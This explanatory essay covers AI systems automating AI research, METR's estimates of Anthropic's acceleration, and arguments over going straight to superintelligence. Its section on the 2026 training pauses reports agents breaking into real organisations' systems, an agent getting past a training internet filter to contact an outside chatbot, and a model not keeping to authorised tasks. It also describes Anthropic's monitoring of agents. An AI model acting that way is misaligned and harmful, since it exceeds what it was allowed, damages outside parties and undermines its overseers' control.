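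Claude has also done a larger piece of research with little help. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed and designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

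Choosing what to do next in research is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's actual next step. This judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

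These results suggest that Claude is improving at small research decisions, such as how to investigate a failed training run, and that it could already be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck. They don't show that it could run a research programme, which involves very different decisions, such as which training method a company should spend a year on.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

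Suppose a research project takes 16 days, eight for writing code and eight for everything else, such as choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes nine days, so the researcher completes less than twice as many projects. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher could only double their output.

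Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analyzed what Anthropic's eightfold figure implies for the speed of research, and a commenter made a similar calculation. If each project needs a fixed amount of code and coding used to take half the time, the amount of code can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time, or that each project now uses more code. Researchers may be writing better tests and trying more ideas, which is useful, or writing code they would not have bothered with if it took any effort. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how to model this.

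Some of the extra work clearly falls between these two. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so Anthropic gained more reliable software rather than four years of an engineer's most valuable work. To capture this distinction, METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and asked separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more value they produce. People who use AI for many quick tasks that were previously not worth doing can report a large gain in speed and a much smaller one in value.

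People are also poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat lower than the fourfold increase its staff reported. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used another staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Faster coding also creates new delays. As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic's engineers could not review it quickly enough, so the company now has Claude check every proposed change too. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Staff also have far more ideas for new projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose between them.

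### Tests on real research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Many of these successes were therefore joint work between a person and an AI. This is consistent with calling the system an intern, but it is still far from a system that could be left to build its successor.

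In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, suggesting that newer models had not become noticeably better at this work even as their scores on other tests rose. This is one person's interpretation of one company's data, but tests based on real research are probably closer than most public benchmarks to the work AI systems would have to do to develop their successors.

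In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test. They gave agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have remembered the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

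Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when an AI approaches their own question differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. Even so, the test measured whether an expert thinks the agent's paper answers the question, which Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up doesn't measure. An agent can fall short on this even if it writes working code and runs every experiment correctly.

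In a much simpler test, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model and then improve it. His first prompt gave almost no detail about how to proceed, yet the AI carried out the whole training process. It then tried and evaluated many improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that had trained it, which Conitzer attributes to the small amount of computing power available to an ordinary user.

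In a sense this AI did build another without human help, but the one it built was much weaker and used well-documented methods. A company could give an agent far more computing power, so we can infer little from the size of Conitzer's model about what is possible inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The trial also doesn't show whether an AI could find the new ideas that might be needed to build a better model than itself. Conitzer says the trial mostly shows that AI can automate many of the necessary steps.

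### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon provides a longer record than any of these tests. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour ones. The time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four.

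A model that completes a task only half the time is not very reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that when METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it found a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If a research project has five tasks and fails when any one of them fails, a model with a 50% chance at each task will finish the project about 3% of the time, and a model with an 80% chance will finish it about a third of the time. The project is much more likely to succeed if a person checks the work after each task and has the model try again when it fails. This is one reason AI can speed up research a great deal under supervision and still do badly alone.

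METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but its measurements above that level are less reliable, as Globaia notes. Longer tasks are expensive to create because someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a person. It is therefore hard to tell from time horizons alone whether progress sped up during 2026.

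The tests also mostly cover work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first models that reason at length before answering. It warned that models may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Much of a researcher's judgement is hard to verify, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

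### Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up

If AI contributes a lot to building its successors, those successors should arrive faster or improve by more. METR looked for this effect between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. In its conclusions, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

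The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Most of this help came from AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

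Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate doesn't really contradict this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

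Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If the staff were roughly right, most of their extra speed did not lead to better models.

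METR's own estimate could also be too high. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true increase was closer to 1.3 times, or to 3 times. A faster pace also does not show that AI progress can keep accelerating without more money, people and computing power. In September, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judged that it could not yet do so.

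METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation as it received more data.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Even thezvi, who has no doubt that progress is accelerating, accepts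 that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the trend otherwise hasn't changed.

METR is still a better source on this question than the company itself. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its researchers also disagreed about parts of the assessment. Under a separate arrangement that Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees have access to the company's internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. That should make later estimates easier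 to trust.

### The training pauses of 2026

People also deliberately paused parts of this work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the trial-and-error training of its newest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Ghaffary points out in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI mentioned the pause in the same September post that described its progress towards automating research.

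A second pause followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

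Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier trial-and-error training for several weeks.

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence allows for "defeaters", including decisions not to continue, and these pauses are small examples. The companies could stop because people still controlled the computers and decided when training restarted. But they stopped only after something had gone wrong and somebody had noticed. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out.

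Problems will get harder for people to notice as AI does more of the work. At Anthropic, automated systems do much of the research and most of the checking. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an automated monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system picks out roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

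The pauses were also short or partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled includes both models.

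## Going straight to superintelligence

The companies that paused in 2026 had been improving their models in steps and selling many of them. People who think AI will or should go straight to superintelligence mean different things by it. Some predict that machines will pass the human level so quickly that there will hardly be a stage of ordinary AGI. Others want a company to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. A third idea is to build an AI that is good at AI research and have it develop the other abilities.

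### Passing the human level

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the prediction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a slow student and Einstein have very similar brains and would be close together on a scale of intelligence that also included mice and possible machines, although people think of them as far apart. A machine that climbed this scale at a steady pace would spend a long time below the human range and then cross it quickly. Bostrom compared it to a train that passes through a station without slowing down.

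He also expected the pace to increase. He treated the speed at which a machine gets more intelligent as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort and skill applied to improving it}}{\text{how hard it is to improve}}$$

Suppose people supply 10 units of effort and the difficulty is 5, so the machine improves by 2 points a year. Later, the machine adds 40 units of its own, and the difficulty doubles to 10. The machine now improves by 5 points a year, even though the work is harder. The growth models make a similar comparison more precisely.

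The history of games gives mixed support to the claim that the human range is narrow. The program Mac Hack entered human chess tournaments in 1967 and played like a modest amateur, but no program beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, only five months later. Comparing this with chess exaggerates the difference, because AlphaGo could already beat a professional at the start of those five months. Still, chess programs took thirty years to go from amateur to champion, which is a long time if the human range is narrow.

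A machine might also never be at an ordinary human level if the first AGI is already superhuman at many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues expect. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on every ability, and a machine scores 400 in mathematics, 300 in programming and 80 in learning an unfamiliar job. By the time its lowest score reaches 100, the machine will already be far better than a typical person at mathematics and programming.

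Even so, superintelligence may not follow quickly. A superintelligence has to excel at virtually every task, so a machine qualifies only once it excels at even its weakest ones. If its ability to learn unfamiliar jobs improves by only 5 points a year, it could excel at mathematics for decades without being a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that today's standard methods are not enough even for AGI. Researchers are still trying to add much longer memory, learning that continues after training, and reliable decisions in changing surroundings.

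### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. All six grow as computers improve, though each has limits.

| Advantage | What it allows | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds | The books may not contain the answer |
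| Fast thinking | More computing power can speed up a line of reasoning or run many at once | Physical experiments take as long as before |
| Large memory | A model can memorise large parts of the internet | A system can store a fact and fail to see when it matters |
| Moving between computers | A system can move to faster or more efficient hardware | Somebody has to build the hardware |
| Exact copying | A company can copy everything a system has learned, and start or stop copies as needed | Every copy starts with the same mistakes |
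| Shared learning | Copies can pool their experience, or even average the changes that training makes to their weights | Watching another agent act may not reveal why its actions worked |

Copying and shared learning have no close human equivalent. Every tax lawyer needs years of training. Once an AI had learned tax law, a company could make a thousand copies without retraining any of them, and each copy could learn from the others' cases.

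Biology may have advantages too. Brains work partly with continuously varying signals, and computers that did the same might use less energy than digital ones. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to compress what they know into general ideas because they can take in and give out information only slowly. In his view, a machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data has less need to do this and might never learn to. Current models seem able to reason with ideas they picked up from human writing, but it isn't clear whether that is enough.

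### Whether a million fast copies would be a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would count as superintelligence. This claim can be checked against their own standard for superintelligence, a machine that does better in one year than tens of thousands of experts do in ten.

Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in ten years. A million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 10 million years of work in one year, about 33 times that quantity.

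Running more copies at higher speed may not improve the quality of their thinking. By definition, an AGI need only match a typical person on most tasks. At ten times human speed, each copy could fit ten years of physics study into that year, but that much study would not usually make a typical person an outstanding physicist. A million competent physicists might never have the idea that one outstanding physicist would have.

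Numbers help most if the copies fail for different reasons. Suppose a problem is so hard that each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

If all the copies fail because they share a blind spot, a million of them have little more chance of succeeding than one. Even if one succeeds, somebody has to recognise its answer among a million others.

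Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He expected a company to get diminishing returns from copies of himself, because a research team needs people who think differently. He said current models are similar because companies use much the same text for their initial training. He thought later training by trial and error was beginning to produce differences. Competition might produce more, since an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another.

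A million copies of an AGI that had only just reached human level would therefore probably fall short of superintelligence. The first AGI is likely to be more capable than that, though. If it was already at expert level in most fields, a million copies could plausibly beat any human organisation on problems that divide into separate parts with easily checked answers, but many important problems are not of this kind. No machine could complete a ten-year trial of a drug's effects in one year, so a sensible standard for superintelligence would leave such tasks out.

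Patel suggested that shared learning could have a larger effect than extra labour. If copies of one model took jobs throughout the economy and combined everything they learned, the model could do every job, which no person can. It would then be superintelligent in practice without having designed a successor. Sutskever expected companies to specialise instead, because becoming excellent at any one kind of work would take a lot of resources. When Patel replied that a single company could put a copy in every job, Sutskever called the argument valid but said his intuition was strongly against it.

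### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, whose first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. They argued that this would protect their research and safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He saw merit in staying out of the competition for customers, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because he thought it valuable for the best AI to be out in the world where people could see it.

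Sutskever had come to care more about the second reason over the previous year. He said that reading an essay about powerful AI has much less effect than watching one work, and that even most AI researchers can't imagine systems very different from those they use. He also said he would release a superintelligence gradually even if SSI went straight to building one. He imagined something more like a very bright, eager fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it, than a finished machine given to everyone.

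Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, within 5 to 20 years. If it takes closer to 20 years, his first reason for changing the plan would apply.

A company with no products also has less money for computing power. SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Sutskever argued that its rivals spent much of their larger budgets on serving customers, selling products and adding features, so the difference in research spending was smaller than it looked. He also argued that important ideas often need little computing power at first. Researchers trained AlexNet, which began the modern boom in neural networks, on two graphics processors. Each experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 processors.

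Patel replied that companies like OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. He also pointed out that other researchers took up the transformer because it kept working at larger scales. Small experiments can turn up fifty promising ideas without showing which of them will still work in a very large model.

In July 2026, SSI made a deal with the chip company Nvidia for access to Nvidia's newest systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The two companies said this would give SSI about ten times as much computing power as before, and Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up. Nvidia also invested in SSI.

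According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published on 26 August, the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI would launch its first language model by early the following week. Sutskever said nothing. Globes also passed on rumours that the model could change its own weights as it read, which would let it keep learning after training, but named nobody who had tested this. No established news organisation appears to have reported a release by early December.

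In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh reported in October that SSI's website still promised "one goal and one product". Singh cites *The Economist*'s figure of $8 billion for SSI's total funding, while Globes gave $7 billion. SSI has shown some of its research to Nvidia, but it has no public model that outsiders could use to judge whether its approach works.

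SSI may face commercial pressure too, because even without customers it depends on investors who expect a return. Globes reported estimates that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

### Automating AI research first

OpenAI is more open about its intermediate goals. In *Research acceleration*, the post that announced its "research intern", the company said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, first described this goal in October 2025, he said the company might completely fail to reach it.

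AI research is an attractive place to start because most of the work happens on computers, and developers can measure many of the results quickly. Success would also speed up work on everything else. An AI might become an excellent researcher while still poor at running a school, and then help build a system that could do both.

OpenAI has not said that it will neglect other abilities in the meantime, and it already sells general-purpose models. Conitzer names four start-ups that work on recursive self-improvement: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive describes its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". But Conitzer doesn't claim that any of the four is postponing broader abilities, so the view that these companies plan to do research first and everything else later is partly an interpretation of what they do.

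Developers following such a plan would not have to release AGI as a product or even aim to build it. The plan's success would depend on whether skill at AI research leads to other skills. An AI system doing this research can easily measure whether a training program runs faster, but may have no good way to measure whether a new model gives wise advice to a grieving family. It might therefore make rapid progress on speeding up training but hardly any on improving the advice.

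Sutskever disliked the focus on self-improvement. He told Patel that companies had become fixated on this one idea because there were more companies than ideas. He would rather build an AI that reliably cared about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cared only about people, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so such an AI might not favour human control. Sutskever accepted that caring about sentient life might not be the best aim.

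Giving an AI the right aim, whatever that is, matters more if that AI builds the next one. Ord warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system after it. A faulty AI researcher could not only mislead its users, as a faulty chatbot can, but also pass its faults on to successors that can operate without it. Developers who automate research first therefore need to know a great deal about that system's aims before they know much about its abilities outside research.

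### Keeping AI private or releasing it in steps

Sutskever's argument for working in private is reasonable. A company that has to launch a product every few months may cut short its safety tests, or move researchers from difficult long-term questions to features that customers want. Public releases also show competitors what is possible. Sutskever noted that other companies learn from a breakthrough that something different can work, even if they don't yet know how.

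Working in private also removes a source of corrections. Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made the final product safe mainly by thinking about it. Aircraft became safer and Linux more reliable largely because people used them, found failures and fixed the causes. Conitzer similarly observes that leading AI models have developed several safety failures in the past two years that he isn't sure anyone had clearly anticipated.

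Gradual release also has weaknesses. Engineers can study a crashed aircraft and fix the others, but a superintelligence might leave people unable to make corrections. Lessons from weaker systems may also stop applying as systems become more capable. Conitzer compares people giving feedback to a far more intelligent AI with a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before a walk, but even many such choices would not prepare it for the question about moving.

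Faster research would make the steps between models larger. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and automation makes progress ten times as fast. Each new model would then contain five years of progress at the old pace. Ord warns that jumps like this would take away society's opportunity to learn from systems of intermediate power. A competitor three months behind would also be missing what used to be thirty months of progress, which might let one company win outright. Developers could respond by releasing models more often, but people can't adapt ten times as fast.

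Keeping development private does not contain the risks either. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A laboratory that has no products on sale can still cause an accident outside its own computers, and outsiders will know less about its systems when that happens.

The argument for gradual release seems stronger, at least while people can still understand and correct what they release. The case for going straight to superintelligence is most useful as a warning that competition can undermine careful work. Companies could also reduce competitive pressure by agreeing on common rules.

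#### Limits on how intelligent AI becomes

OpenAI proposed rules of this kind in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles: AI's intelligence relative to people should have limits, which could change as safety methods improve, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have grown more capable.

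Sutskever had told Patel a year earlier that a cap on the most powerful AI would help, but that he didn't know how to impose one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

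For example, a model that gave one word a probability of $\frac{1}{2}$ and the next a probability of $\frac{1}{8}$ has a perplexity of $\sqrt{16} = 4$. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

Perplexity is quick to calculate and harder to cheat on than many tests, as long as the text is new to the model. But training by trial and error can make a model much better at proofs without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a company runs, so a limit based on it alone wouldn't distinguish one copy of an AI researcher from a million.

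An agreement of this kind would require companies to develop AI in steps, but not to sell it at each step. SSI could in principle follow it by showing its safeguards to inspectors. This might keep much of the benefit of a straight shot, and outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own account, but the public would not get time to adjust. The proposal depends on competitors joining. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether others were working to comparable standards.

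### How long it could take after AI research is automated

People often forecast when superintelligence will arrive, but less often how long it will take once AI can do AI research. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 in his baseline scenario, but this forecast doesn't include an estimate of how long the explosion would take.

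In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, an AI company automates programming in March 2027 and has a superintelligence around the end of that year. The company runs 200,000 copies of its automated programmer, but at first its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because other parts of the research slow the copies down. The later acceleration depends on AI learning to do those parts too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario as one concrete and plausible story, so it does not show that a gap of under a year is typical.

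Respondents to an older survey expected much longer intervals. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked AI researchers and others how long superintelligence would take to arrive after the first machine able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The survey starts from a broadly capable machine, whereas an automated AI researcher might still be bad at most jobs. The respondents also answered long before modern language models existed.

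In Burtsev's simulations, the interval ranged from months to decades depending on the strength of the feedback, which shows why these forecasts differ so much. A short interval requires AI to do nearly all the research, experiments to keep up with ideas, and nobody to stop the process.

A rough calculation can show how long reaching superintelligence might take if automation didn't speed up AI research. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of the first AGI, and that a million copies would be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, which would give the company a million copies after three years. If spending on chips stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work would still fall about fourfold a year, so the same increase would take five years. Both figures assume that present trends continue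 and that more copies keep helping, though the second is the weaker assumption. They also assume that the computing power each copy needs doesn't grow.

Forecasts may also be about different kinds of machine. Conitzer describes three outcomes that people imagine if self-improvement succeeds. In the mildest, AI becomes much better at digital work such as hacking and proving theorems. In another, it also acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories of robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. In the most extreme, it thinks in terms that people can't understand. He doesn't know of anyone who has carefully worked out which to expect. Someone who forecasts superintelligence within months could be right about digital work and wrong about the rest. Conitzer notes that Anthropic expects other bottlenecks to set the pace of most people's lives, since greater intelligence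 can't reveal a drug's effects over decades any sooner.

### What would be left for brain research

If people need an AGI to work out how the brain is organised, somebody must have built that AGI without this knowledge. Engineers would then already have a method for building general intelligence, which they could try to improve. They would not need to learn how to build it from the brain, as the prior-AGI argument assumes.

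Brain research could still matter if the first method stopped improving. Sutskever expected in 2025 that current approaches would go some distance and then "peter out", because people generalise from experience far better than models do. He thought this gap pointed to an undiscovered principle of machine learning, though he allowed that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think. AI has advanced a great deal since, and he may have been wrong about where progress would stop. But if an AGI learned slowly, studying how people learn quickly might be worthwhile.

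Studying the brain could also lead to AI that uses less power. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a million of them use about 20 megawatts. Leading AI chips each draw roughly a kilowatt. If every copy of an AGI needed one chip, a million copies would need about a gigawatt, fifty times as much. Genewein and colleagues mention artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, chips modelled on the brain and analog computing as possible ways to greatly reduce power use. These would let a company run more copies even if no copy became more intelligent.

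Sutskever also asked how evolution gave people a reliable desire for others to think well of them, and an answer could help with AI safety. Genes could make people like the smell of food by connecting a sensor to the brain's reward system. But there is no sensor for social approval, and a large part of the brain has to work out what is going on before a person can care about it.

He considered whether genes mark a fixed place in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there. He rejected this idea because some children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Finding the real mechanism might help researchers give an AI stable concerns about things it has to learn to recognise. It would not be a complete answer, since the desire for approval also leads people to flatter and lie.

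Research on how brains produce social desires would be most useful before anyone builds a superintelligence. If people wait for an AGI to do it, the results may come too late to influence the systems that follow. That is an argument for starting now, with the narrow AI that neuroscientists already have.

The prior-AGI claim does not give developers a reason to build a superintelligence directly, even if only a superintelligence could work out how the brain works. A superintelligence is also a general intelligence, so if building general intelligence requires understanding the brain, developers who lack that understanding can't build a superintelligence either. If building general intelligence doesn't require it, they may be able to build a less powerful AGI the same way, and would need some other reason not to stop there.

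They might want a superintelligence to cure brain diseases, for example, but they would still have to show that the benefit was worth the risk and that a less powerful system couldn't do the job. Sutskever told Patel that developers could make many narrow superintelligent systems. A system that was far better than any person at neuroscience, but not much use for anything else, might explain a great deal about the brain. Such a system might be hard to keep narrow because neuroscience draws on so many kinds of reasoning, but developers could find that out gradually.
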